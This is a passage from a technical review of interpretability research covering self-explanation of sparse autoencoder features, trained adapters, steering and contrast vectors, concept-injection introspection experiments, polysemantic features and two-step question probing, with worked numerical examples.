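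Win rates from a third agent are harder to interpret. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had the same model write a one-pass label and then revise it up to four times. They tested each version on twelve texts that should activate the feature and twelve matched controls. A revised version ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if five equally good descriptions were ranked at random, one of the four revised ones would come first 80% of the time. The revisions resemble one another, so the right baseline is lower than 80%, but clearly not as low as 50%.

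Agents can also work without a corpus, which was one of the main reasons for using self-explanation. Liu and colleagues ran every token in Gemma's vocabulary through the model by itself and recorded which ones activated the feature. Labels based on this evidence scored 72.7 at first and 88.5 after feedback, close to the 91.4 for labels that started from corpus examples. Some features need more context. One did not respond to any single token, but the agent changed the text around the token and discovered that the feature responded to words such as "flawless" and "manageable" after "Despite".

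The agents' main disadvantage is the number of tokens they use. Liu and colleagues' agent uses about 758,000 language-model tokens per feature, although this includes describing the feature's effect on the output. At that rate, an SAE with 16,384 features would need about 12 billion tokens. SAEExplainer also needs many generated texts during training, around 120,000 per round for Gemma 2 9B, but it can then describe the rest of the dictionary without generating more texts.

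## Steering vectors and contrast vectors

Directions made by contrasting prompts have an expected answer, unlike SAE features. In tests on these directions, the untrained method almost never names the right topic, while a trained adapter usually does if its training data included directions of the same kind. Researchers can also use these directions to test whether a model recognises an injected vector or whether the vector only makes it more likely to produce a related word.

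### Fifty thousand Wikipedia topics

Pepper and colleagues began with about 50,000 titles from Wikipedia's list of vital articles. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a request beginning "Tell me about" and up to 20 short descriptions, each of which had to identify the topic uniquely. "The author of Die Lorelei" was acceptable for Heinrich Heine, but "German poet and writer of the 19th century" was not. Claude sometimes interpreted a title inconsistently. For example, it described Left Ginza, part of the Mandaean scripture, as a district of Tokyo in some answers. Filtering out such cases left 49,637 topics.

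The team recorded the activations for the contrast vectors at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, on the last token before the answer. At that token the model has processed the whole request and is about to write about the topic, so the vector should represent the topic and not just the last word of its name.

The main score is recall@1, the share of descriptions that are closer to the right topic than to any other. Random guesses would get 0.002%. At one fixed scale, the untrained method scored 0.04% on held-out topics and a full-rank adapter scored 82.9%. Fine-tuning Llama itself with LoRA gave 81.6%. The standard errors imply a test set of about 5,000 topics, so 0.04% is about two topics.

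With six scales per topic, the scores were higher:

| Method, best of six scales | Recall@1 | Recall@100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-rank adapter trained on topics | 93.7% | 99.6% |
| Scalar affine adapter trained on topics | 79.4% | 97.9% |
| Scalar affine adapter trained on Llama Scope features | 8.7% | 44.6% |
| Scalar affine adapter trained on Goodfire features | 8.4% | 42.9% |
| Scalar affine plus low rank, Goodfire features | 2.8% | 19.9% |
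| Scalar affine plus low rank, Llama Scope features | 0.8% | 13.4% |
| Untrained | 1.3% | 17.2% |

For these scores, the team counted whichever of the six descriptions ranked the right topic highest. A user who doesn't know a vector's topic can't choose that way, so 82.9% is a better guide to what they would get from the full-rank adapter.

Although the untrained method scored only 1.3%, it put the right topic among the nearest hundred 17.2% of the time, compared with about 1% for six random guesses. Llama's definitions are therefore often in the right area but too vague to single out one topic, as one would expect from a prompt that asks for a meaning. For example, "a poet who wrote in German" fits dozens of articles.

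The scalar affine adapter supports this explanation. It reached 79.4% even though its bias is the same for every topic, so Llama could apparently already turn most of these vectors into names once the bias made it likely to answer with a name. This is less true of other models. The same kind of adapter reached 46.9% in Gemma 2 9B and only 8.3% in Qwen2.5 7B, while full-rank adapters reached 81.3% and 52.6%, respectively. In Qwen, the adapter had to change the vectors' directions as well as indicate the kind of answer.

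Pepper and colleagues also tried a request that wasn't in the data, about "propagating gradients back through a neural network". All five descriptions they generated were about backpropagation. The request doesn't contain that word, but its wording is close, so this is a fairly easy case.

Larger models did better. Pepper and colleagues trained full-rank adapters for Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on vectors from the middle half of each model's layers. To estimate a ceiling, they had each model describe the topics in ordinary text without naming them. The ceiling scores stopped rising at an intermediate size, but the adapters' scores kept rising, so larger models' greater knowledge of the topics doesn't fully explain the improvement. The untrained method stayed below 2% on recall@100 at every size. Adapter size may also contribute to the improvement, because a full-rank adapter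 grows with the width of the residual stream. The 14B and 32B models have the same width, and the 32B model did worse when each was tested at its best layer (32.3% against 39.9% on recall@1).

### Why an adapter for features doesn't work for topics

No adapter trained on SAE features reached 9%, probably partly because of the style of the labels. An adapter trained on feature labels learns to produce phrases such as "references to German poets". Heine would rarely be the nearest topic to such a phrase, but he could well be among the nearest hundred. With the scalar affine adapters, the right topic is indeed among the nearest hundred more than 40% of the time.

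Transfer in the other direction, from topics to SAE features, was better in Llama. The scalar affine adapter trained only on topics scored 39.3% on generation for Llama Scope features, compared with 30.1% for the untrained method. The full-rank adapter, which was the best one for topics, scored only 22.1%. Pepper and colleagues write that this pattern replicates in Gemma 2 9B, but their scores there don't really support that. The scalar affine adapter scored 17.1% and the full-rank one 16.5%, both well below the untrained method's 28.5%.

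Pepper and colleagues attribute the different behaviour of full-rank adapters to the geometry of the two sets of vectors. The points (1, 1.1), (2, 1.9) and (3, 3.1) have two coordinates each, but they lie almost on a line, so one number, the position along the line, describes each point almost completely. Similarly, the topic vectors have 4,096 coordinates, but over 90% of their variance lies in about 200 dimensions, while SAE directions spread over nearly the whole space.

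This limits how much a full-rank adapter can memorise. Its matrix has 16.8 million entries, but if the inputs vary along only 200 dimensions, the part that acts on those dimensions has 200 × 4,096, or about 820,000. There are more than 200 training topics for each of those dimensions, so the matrix can't fit the label of one topic without changing its output for many others. For Goodfire's features, the equivalent ratio is about 11 per dimension.

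A control supports this account. When Pepper and colleagues trained a full-rank adapter with only the article title for each topic, instead of all its descriptions, the validation loss still fell throughout training.

The geometry explains why a full-rank adapter works on topics, but not why the scalar affine adapters trained on features fail on them. Those adapters scale every direction equally, so they can't specialise in the dimensions that SAE features use. The bias is a more likely cause, since it's the part that learns the style. With the low-rank addition, the geometry may matter as well, because that addition learns to treat some directions differently, and it reduced recall@1 from 8.7% to 0.8% for the adapter trained on Llama Scope.

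The small number of dimensions may come from how the team made the vectors. Every request has nearly the same wording, and every recording comes from the same position. A steering vector for flattery or refusal comes from quite different prompts and could lie mostly outside those 200 dimensions, so the 93.7% doesn't measure how well the adapter would describe one.

### A refusal direction and its parts

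For steering vectors that change behaviour, the evidence is much thinner. In *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* (2024), Kharlapenko and colleagues tried untrained self-explanation on a direction that makes Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, refuse requests. They obtained it by comparing the model's weights with those of a copy that somebody had altered to stop it refusing. Phi-3 gave three kinds of description:

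- a lack of interest, or a refusal to deal with something
- a lack of trust in something, or an unwillingness to depend on it
- an apology, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that."

The first is a good description, and the second is only loosely related. The apology is harder to classify. It could be an example of what the direction represents, or the direction could be making the model refuse this request as it would any other. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that at large scales the model did seem to refuse the request for an explanation.

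They also split steering vectors into SAE features, which a researcher can then explain one at a time. The aim is to approximate the vector v with a few decoder directions:

v ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₖwₖ

The method, gradient pursuit, picks the feature whose direction best matches v, subtracts its contribution, and picks the feature that best matches the remainder, adjusting the coefficients as it goes. With the toy dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and v = (3, 5), the dot products are 3, 5 and 5.8, so the method picks (0.6, 0.8) first. Subtracting 5.8 times that direction leaves a remainder of (−0.48, 0.36). If coefficients must be positive, as SAE activations are, the best match for this remainder is (0, 1). The best coefficients for the pair are 5 and 1, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 5).

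For the refusal direction, the method found two features. Kharlapenko and colleagues recognised both as related to refusal from the texts that activate them most, and noted that one seems to fire more on apologies. They used self-explanation on the parts of a different vector, one they had found by searching for a change at layer 10 that would have a large effect on layer 20 while Phi-3 multiplied 3,940 by 3,892. It also split into two features:

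| Strongest activations | Self-explanation | Effect of adding the feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worked solutions to maths problems, where the numbered steps begin | Often contains "no" | The model writes "NO" and breaks down at high scales |
| "Hmmm, let me think" after a maths question | "calculate" | Instructions turn into arithmetic problems |

In both cases, the self-explanation fits the feature's effect on the output. For the "no" feature, it has no obvious connection to the activating texts. One would expect this kind of mismatch from injecting a decoder direction, but two features are far too few to establish a pattern, and Kharlapenko and colleagues themselves call these results weak.

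Splitting a steering vector into SAE features can also give a misleading list of parts. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne et al., 2024) identifies two causes. Steering vectors fall outside the range of inputs that SAEs are designed for, and they can contain features with meaningful negative coefficients, which an SAE can't express because its activations are never negative. For example, a politeness vector is the average activation on polite text minus the average on rude text, so it may contain a feature for insults with a negative coefficient. A researcher who explained only the positive features would miss the rude side of the contrast.

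Kharlapenko and colleagues split a sycophancy vector into three features. The vector came from the difference between answers that flatter the user's opinion and answers that don't. Judging by their activating texts, the features seem to concern answers (some of them incorrect), repeated phrases and multiple-choice questions. None of them is obviously about agreeing with the user, so even perfect self-explanations of these features wouldn't have shown what the vector was for.

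### Asking whether a model notices an injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude models, made by Anthropic, that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. The question "What is the meaning of X?" assumes that X means something, but Lindsey's prompt left that open. To make each concept vector, Lindsey took the activations for "Tell me about {word}" and subtracted the average for other words, a method Pepper and colleagues later adopted for their topics. Lindsey added the vector to the residual stream from just before the question until the end of the answer, rather than at a placeholder.

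With 50 random words, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, reported an injection and named the word in about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and at a good strength. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, and much higher strengths made the answers incoherent. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one.

Two other teams repeated the experiment on open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mainly used Gemma 3 27B, with 500 concepts. The table also gives false alarms, the trials in which a model reported an injection when there was none.

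| Model | Strength | Detects an injection | Detects it and names the concept | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.5 to 6 | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on layer | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 to 10 | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on layer | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |

At a strength of 4, Gemma's detection rate rises to about 39%. Strengths aren't comparable between models, because each strength multiplies a concept vector whose length depends on the model. In most of these experiments, the highest useful strength for a given model is only about twice the lowest.

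Some of the rates make detection look more reliable than it is. Lederman and Mahowald excluded incoherent answers, and for Llama they kept only steering strengths at which detection reached at least 25% at some layer. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

The low false-alarm rate depends on training after pretraining. Pretrained Gemma, before any training as an assistant, reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues tested another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, at different stages of its training and found that it could first distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one after DPO, a training method that SAEExplainer also uses.

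### Detecting, naming and being pushed

A model can name a vector's concept correctly without having recognised it. Adding a vector for "love" makes the word "love" more likely, so a model asked what it is thinking about may begin "I am thinking about" and then finish with "love". Lindsey uses this example to explain the requirement that an introspective report come from some internal representation of the model's state, rather than from a direct translation of the state into words. Self-explanation prompts the model to make such a translation, so a good description of a feature isn't introspection by this standard.

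The yes-or-no question is harder to answer by accident, because a vector for "bread" has no obvious connection with the word "yes". There are still several ways in which it could produce one, and Lindsey tested them in Opus 4.1:

| Possible explanation | Control | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An injection makes the model answer yes to anything | Unrelated questions whose answer is no | No increase in yes answers |
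| Answering yes is the easiest way to get to the injected word | If there is no injection, the model may discuss any concept it likes | Detection in 18% of 50 trials, about as before |
| Any large disturbance will do | Random vectors, four times as strong as the concept vectors | Detection in 9 of 100 trials |

The judge also required Opus to report the injection before mentioning the concept. Otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own strange answer.

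Lederman and Mahowald used stricter controls, with questions that resemble the real one. They injected a concept into Qwen and asked whether a different model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often as it did when asked about itself, so the injection there may just make it say yes to this sort of question. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the better layers, it said yes to the question about itself more often than to any of the control questions, so it does detect some injections, but fewer than the raw rates suggest.

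Macar and colleagues found evidence against the idea that some concept vectors simply push towards "yes". They took pairs of concepts that Gemma detects well and injected the difference between the two vectors, in both directions. In 23% of pairs, both injections produced a yes. If detection depended on a push along one direction, reversing the vector would reverse the push, so at most one injection could produce a yes.

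Naming is a different matter, and here the evidence that the model is being steered is strong. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, 75% of its guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21%. If the model could perceive the concept dimly, wrong guesses should be related to it, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is, and that correct names come from the usual effect of steering on the text. Three further experiments fit this:

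- Lederman and Mahowald made the concept word visible in the prompt, by putting "Bread" where the model had previously replied "Ok". At one layer, correct names in Qwen rose from 6% to 24%. Detection rose too, but by at most 11 points at any layer.
- They stopped the injection before the answer began. Detection hardly changed, but for injections at layer 50 and later, Qwen mentioned the concept much less often.
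- They counted words. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, and correct ones after 15 to 43, depending on the layer. The vector seems to need time to overcome the model's default guess.

Detection and naming also differ inside the model. Macar and colleagues found features in Gemma's later layers that promote the answer "No" and become less active after an injection. Setting these features back to their normal values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. To measure naming, they started the model's answer with a statement that it had detected an injected thought, so that it only had to supply the concept. Naming fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection worked best for injections in the middle layers, while naming kept improving for later ones. That makes sense if naming mostly requires the vector to reach the output, since a vector added near the end passes through few layers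 that could weaken it.

A model can retain information about a concept after the injection stops. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed an earlier turn of the conversation, then removed the vector before the model answered. According to Macar and colleagues, the detection rate was 0.3% with the ordinary prompt and 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how this kind of introspection might work. The model could also pick the injected concept from a list. Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them.

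Singh and colleagues accept that models detect injections accurately, but ask whether they do so by representing their own state or by reacting to an irregularity in their processing and reporting it. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to report injected concepts, including ones it hadn't seen in training. In a later version, their best model detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2%, without false alarms. These high rates don't settle the question because, as Singh and colleagues point out, fine-tuning may install a mechanism for the task instead of revealing one that was already there.

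Macar and colleagues got a similar improvement with much less training. They added a single bias vector to one layer of Gemma, the same for every concept, and trained it on 400 concepts. On 100 other concepts, the model's detection rate rose by 75 percentage points, and the rate at which it both detected and correctly named the concept rose by 55 points, still with no false alarms. As with Pepper and colleagues' adapters, a large improvement came from a vector that contains nothing about the particular concept. This suggests that the untrained model's difficulty is partly in how to answer rather than in accessing the concept.

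### What this means for a description of a vector

When the aim is to label a direction, it often doesn't matter whether the model recognises the concept or the vector pushes it into writing the word, because the word depends on the vector in both cases. Self-explanation also has an advantage over concept injection: the vector is added only at the placeholder, not while the model writes its answer. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, stopping the injection before the answer made no significant difference to concept mentions for injections at layers 20 to 40. Self-explanation usually injects at even earlier layers.

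The distinction matters more for steering vectors, which are meant to change what a model does. A vector for refusal can make the model refuse to explain it, and a vector for flattery might produce a flattering answer that never mentions flattery. Such an answer demonstrates what the vector does, but researchers using self-explanation to find that out may mistake it for a failed explanation or a description of something else. Running the same prompt at several scales should help, since Phi-3 defined refusal in some of its answers and refused only at high scales.

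Another weakness is that a self-explanation prompt always gets a description, even for a zero vector. Combining the two questions could address this, because a model that is first asked whether there is anything to describe can answer no. But a yes wouldn't show that the direction has a meaning, since Opus also detected some random vectors and then attached words to them. A no would be weak evidence that the direction has no meaning, because even the best of the untrained models missed nearly half of the injected concepts.

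## Directions that carry more than one meaning

A direction is polysemantic if it is active on unrelated kinds of text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to neurons and proposes SAEs as a way to find directions with one meaning each. SAEs have reduced polysemanticity but not removed it. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes an SAE feature that fires on both "it was too hot" and "me too", and another that mixes two senses of "cookies".

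Some of this mixing follows from how SAEs learn. According to *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), an SAE with fewer features than the model has concepts will merge parts of correlated concepts, because this improves the reconstruction. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves that a stricter limit on polysemanticity reduces either an SAE's sparsity or its accuracy. The most important features may be among the worst affected. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of total activation are systematically less interpretable than the rest.

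### A question that expects one answer

Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles. The original self-explanation prompt is a request for "the meaning" of a word, followed by an opening quotation mark for the answer. A model can still give several senses, as a dictionary does, but nothing in the prompt encourages this.

A list of senses isn't good evidence that a feature is polysemantic either. When Nguyen injected the feature for words beginning with "Char", one of Gemma's answers was that "char" can have different meanings depending on the context, followed by a list that included a sheet of felt and an ornament in a watch.

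Training makes a single answer more likely. Pepper and colleagues train their adapters to make the model produce one short description followed by a closing quotation mark. The model that Meng and colleagues trained completes the words "The target concept is:" with at most 15 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. When filtering their data, they also told the judge to reject features that mix unrelated meanings and to give a low score to labels that list different ones. Their model therefore had few chances to learn to name two meanings, and doing so would rarely have improved its score on the test sets.

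Always taking the most probable token can completely hide one of a direction's meanings. Suppose the first word of the answer decides the subject, and the model gives 60% probability to a word that leads to Socrates and 40% to one that leads to Los Angeles. It will describe Socrates every time. With random sampling, the chance that five answers all miss Los Angeles is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the split is 95% to 5%, the chance is about 77%.

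The usual scores don't reliably show that a description has left out a meaning. Generation scoring doesn't penalise narrow descriptions, so one that mentions only Socrates can score 100%. Detection scoring does penalise them. If half of the active texts are about Los Angeles, the judge will reject those, so the F1 is 0.67 even if it makes no other mistakes. But a user who sees 0.67 can't tell whether the description leaves out a second meaning or is slightly wrong about the feature's only meaning.

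Kharlapenko and colleagues write that their method covers the full range of a feature's activations simultaneously. The input does cover that range, since the feature adds the same decoder direction whenever it is active, but the phrase the model generates may not.

Running several scales can produce more than one description, but it doesn't show whether the descriptions reflect separate meanings. For feature 8102 in the 70B Llama model, an adapter from Pepper and colleagues gave "Formal or polite language" at a scale of 2.1 and a definition of "to condescend" or "to stoop" at 8.9. The detection F1 was 0.75 for the first description and 0.00 for the second, while the generation scores were 0% and 100%.

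Pepper and colleagues interpret such pairs as the periphery and the core of one concept. But an F1 of 0.00 means that the judge, using the second description, correctly identified none of the stored active texts, and a feature's core concept would presumably appear in at least some of them. Two separate meanings could produce these scores. So could a feature that is weakly active on a lot of ordinary text, because the generation score counts any activation, however weak. The strength of the activations would help distinguish between these two explanations.

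### Adding two features together

Combining two known features produces a direction whose contents are known. Nguyen averaged the vectors of Gemma 2B's features for "France" (7656) and "capital cities" (7154) and injected the result. The answers referred to Paris, though some named regional capitals or described towns. Nguyen attributed this to the second feature, which also covers regional capitals.

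If a model mentions Paris when the "France" and "capital cities" features are injected together, it may have combined them, but it may also have detected only one and guessed. Injecting each feature alone and counting the mentions of Paris would show how much the combination adds. A less famous capital would also make a harder test.

Meng and colleagues did something similar with their trained Gemma 3 27B model. They gave two directions equal weights of 0.1, which add up to the 0.2 they use for a single feature:

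h′ = h + n̄(0.1 ŵ₁ + 0.1 ŵ₂)

Here ŵ₁ and ŵ₂ are the two decoder directions scaled to length 1, and n̄ is the average length of the residual stream, as before. If the directions are at right angles, the added vector has length 0.14n̄, so the injection is weaker than with one feature. The table lists all seven published pairs.

| First feature alone | Second feature alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- |
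| exhaustion and fatigue | deadlines and timeframes | deadlines and exhaustion |
| river names and descriptions | overflowing | river overflow |
| love and enthusiasm | coffee and its contexts | love of coffee |
| firmware updates and security | version numbers | software version numbers |
| symptoms of conditions | assessment and assessment tools | assessment and symptom |
| coffee and its contexts | morning time | morning coffee |
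| fragrant scents and aromas | coffee and its contexts | coffee and its aroma |

Most of these answers contain something recognisable from both parts, so they are better evidence than Paris that the model can use both. The clearest case is "deadlines and exhaustion", which isn't a stock phrase that either feature would suggest by itself. "Morning coffee" and "software version numbers" are weaker evidence, because a model with only one of the parts could have produced them by completing a familiar phrase.

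Meng and colleagues selected the examples and don't report how often the model names both features when they are injected together. Three of the seven pairs include the same coffee feature, and in every pair the two meanings fit together easily. A mixture of coffee and version numbers would be closer to a polysemantic feature like the one for Socrates and Los Angeles. Given that mixture, the model might list both meanings, name only one, or invent a connection between them.

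An explanation that invents a connection between a feature's meanings would be the most misleading result. Suppose a single SAE feature fired on texts about love and on texts about coffee. "Love of coffee" would describe only the overlap between the two subjects and leave out most of the texts that activate the feature.

The decoder direction alone doesn't show whether a feature needs one meaning or both to activate. In a toy example, love is the direction (1, 0), coffee is (0, 1), and a feature's encoder and decoder directions are both (0.71, 0.71). The table shows the feature's activation with two encoder biases.

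| Text | Residual stream | Activation, bias −0.5 | Activation, bias −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About love | (1, 0) | 0.21 | 0 |
| About coffee | (0, 1) | 0.21 | 0 |
| About love of coffee | (1, 1) | 0.92 | 0.42 |

With a bias of −0.5, the feature fires on either love or coffee, so "love of coffee" describes it poorly. That description is exactly right if the bias is −1, because the feature then fires only when both are present. The injected vector is the same in both cases, so a model given only that vector cannot tell them apart.

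Texts can reveal the difference, but the top-activating texts may not. In the toy example, the text about both love and coffee activates the feature most strongly whichever bias the feature has, so a labeller who reads only the top texts could also write "love of coffee". Examples from the whole range of activations would include texts about love alone and coffee alone, if the feature responds to them.

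Generation scoring has the same weakness, because texts about loving coffee activate the feature with either bias. A better test would use texts about each part without the other, such as a love letter that doesn't mention coffee.

### Reversing a feature

Meng and colleagues also injected features with a negative scale, which subtracts the direction from the residual stream. They show three pairs of features. The last column gives the cosine between the two decoder directions in each pair.

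| Feature | Normal answer | Reversed answer | Cosine within the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40105 | lessons learned | lesson plan | 0.090 |
| 111800 | lessons | lesson plan | |
| 7905 | recent events and time | dates and years | 0.178 |
| 154632 | recent events | dates and years | |
| 8988 | more information | how to do something | 0.002 |
| 6187 | accessing information or services | to do | |

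None of the answers for the reversed directions describes an opposite, and there is little reason to expect one. Feature activations are never negative, so a standard SAE never subtracts a decoder direction from its reconstruction. If a text has nothing to do with lessons, the feature contributes zero. Training therefore gives the reversed direction no particular meaning. If the SAE has learned a concept's opposite, that opposite normally has its own feature.

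Reversing a steering vector made from two sets of prompts has a natural meaning. For example, the reverse of a politeness vector is a rudeness vector.

Meng and colleagues conclude that their model captures how meaning changes with the sign of a direction. Their evidence is that the answers within each pair are similar, even though the low cosines show that the two directions have little in common. But it is unclear why subtracting a direction for lessons should still produce an answer about lessons. The model was never trained on negative scales.

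Six selected features also aren't enough to rule out coincidence. "To do" and "dates and years" are so vague that the model might give them as answers for many unfamiliar vectors. Reversing several hundred unrelated features would show how often the same phrases come up.

### The unstated step in two-step questions

An ordinary activation naturally mixes several kinds of information. At a single token, the residual stream may contain the word itself, its grammatical role, the topic of the text and whatever the model has computed so far. Pepper and colleagues tested whether self-explanation could recover one specific piece of information from this mixture.

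They used prompts such as "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of". Llama 3.1 8B answers "Athens" immediately, without mentioning Plato. Plato is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the two steps. The team kept only questions that the model answered correctly without writing out its reasoning, and whose bridge entity it could name when asked directly. This left 5,546 questions, or 12% of the data set, from which they sampled 500.

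For each question, they took activations at 20 token positions in each of 32 layers and generated ten descriptions of each activation, 6,400 in all. A question counted as a success if any description contained any of the bridge entity's names. The best adapter was a scalar affine one trained on Wikipedia topics.

| Method | Questions with at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| Adapter trained on Wikipedia topics | 91.0% |
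| Adapter trained on SAE features | 66.4% |
| Untrained | 56.4% |

The adapter trained on topics failed on only two questions where the untrained method succeeded, so an adapter trained on fairly clean vectors can still be useful on mixtures. The explainer that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on single features was also useful on mixtures.

The difference between the two adapters shows that training affects which part of a mixture the model describes. Pepper and colleagues found that the adapter trained on SAE features often named the current input token, even for activations from later layers. Many SAE features represent particular tokens, so this adapter had learned to name them. The other adapter, trained on contrast vectors for Wikipedia topics, had learned to ignore the token and describe the topic. At the word "Republic", both "Republic" and "Plato" could accurately describe something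 in the activation.

Because each method had 6,400 attempts per question, success on a question is weak evidence about any single description. On the questions where both the topic adapter and the untrained method succeeded, the bridge entity appeared in 4.26% of the adapter's descriptions (about 273 of 6,400) and 0.38% of the untrained method's (about 24 of 6,400).

Even a model that named Plato in only one description out of 2,000 would have a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 6,400 descriptions. Some of the successes could therefore come from guesses that have little to do with the two-step question. Pepper and colleagues don't report how often "Plato" appears when they inject activations from an unrelated question, which would give a baseline.

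The researchers could search for "Plato" because they already knew the answer. Someone who didn't know it would have around 6,100 other descriptions to consider and would need a reason to pick out the 273. The bridge entity might stand out if the other descriptions were scattered over hundreds of subjects, but it might not if "Athens" or "ancient Greece" appeared more often. To judge this, one would need to know how often the most frequent name is the correct one, which Pepper and colleagues don't report.

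The low percentages understate how well the method works, because many of the activations come from positions where the answer can't yet be present. For example, the model can't infer Plato before it has read "Republic". A user can leave out those positions without knowing the answer. At its best single layer, the adapter found the bridge entity in 73.0% of questions, but choosing that layer required knowing the answers to at least some of the questions.

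Linear probes found the bridge entity nearly as often. Pepper and colleagues trained these simple classifiers, one for each layer, to match an activation to an entity from a fixed list. The best probe found the bridge entity in 67.0% of questions, and all of them together found it in 85.6%. The adapter's main advantage is that it doesn't need a list written in advance, which matters most when the answer is unknown. But without a list, the model can write anything, including wrong answers that a list would rule out.

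Finding Plato also doesn't prove that the model used Plato to get to Athens. Llama may associate *The Republic* with its author in any sentence that mentions the book. Injecting activations from a sentence that doesn't need the author, such as one about the book's length, would show how much of the signal comes from this association. A more direct test of whether the model relied on Plato would be to change the activation at that point and see whether the answer changes.

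### Sampling more answers and asking more questions

No one appears to have published an experiment that involved injecting known polysemantic SAE features and counting how many of their meanings the model named. The feature for "Sara" and "trace" provides only one example of failure. Joint injection uses mixtures that researchers built from compatible parts, and the two-step questions test whether the model can find one item, not whether it can name the rest.

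The "too" feature (2827), which mixes two senses, would be a good place to start. *MetaSAEs* reports a second SAE, trained differently, in which separate features represent "too hot" (4741) and "me too" (14213). A researcher could first check that the model defines these as "excessively" and "also", then inject the mixed feature and count how often each definition appears. The prompt that asks for a repetition wouldn't distinguish the senses, because "too" is the correct answer for both.

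The simplest remedy is to sample many answers at several scales. But low scales also produce contradictory answers for features with only one meaning, so disagreement doesn't show that a feature has two. Writing texts based on each answer and checking whether the texts activate the feature would remove many wrong candidates. Pepper and colleagues already do this for six descriptions, but they keep only the best one. Keeping every description that passes could reveal a second meaning without extra work.

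Pepper and colleagues suggest another remedy, training an adapter on many different questions so that "the question selects which aspect to surface", but they haven't tested it. It should work best when the parts of a mixture are of different kinds. One question could ask which word is at this position and another could ask which person the text is about, which would separate "Republic" from "Plato". A mixture of Socrates and Los Angeles is harder to separate, because the user needs some reason to ask about places as well as people.

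Methods based on texts can look for several meanings more directly. Han and colleagues designed their agent partly for this purpose, arguing that labels written in one pass often fail to account for features with several distinct patterns. The agent tests each hypothesis separately, so it can accept two unrelated ones. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) make the same criticism of existing labels in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. They propose a structured format for explanations and test each one on sentences that do not activate the feature but closely resemble those that do.

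A researcher can also change the SAE instead of the question. *MetaSAEs* trains a second SAE with a penalty on features that break down into simpler ones. This SAE has separate directions for the two senses of "too", so a researcher could ask about each with an ordinary self-explanation prompt.
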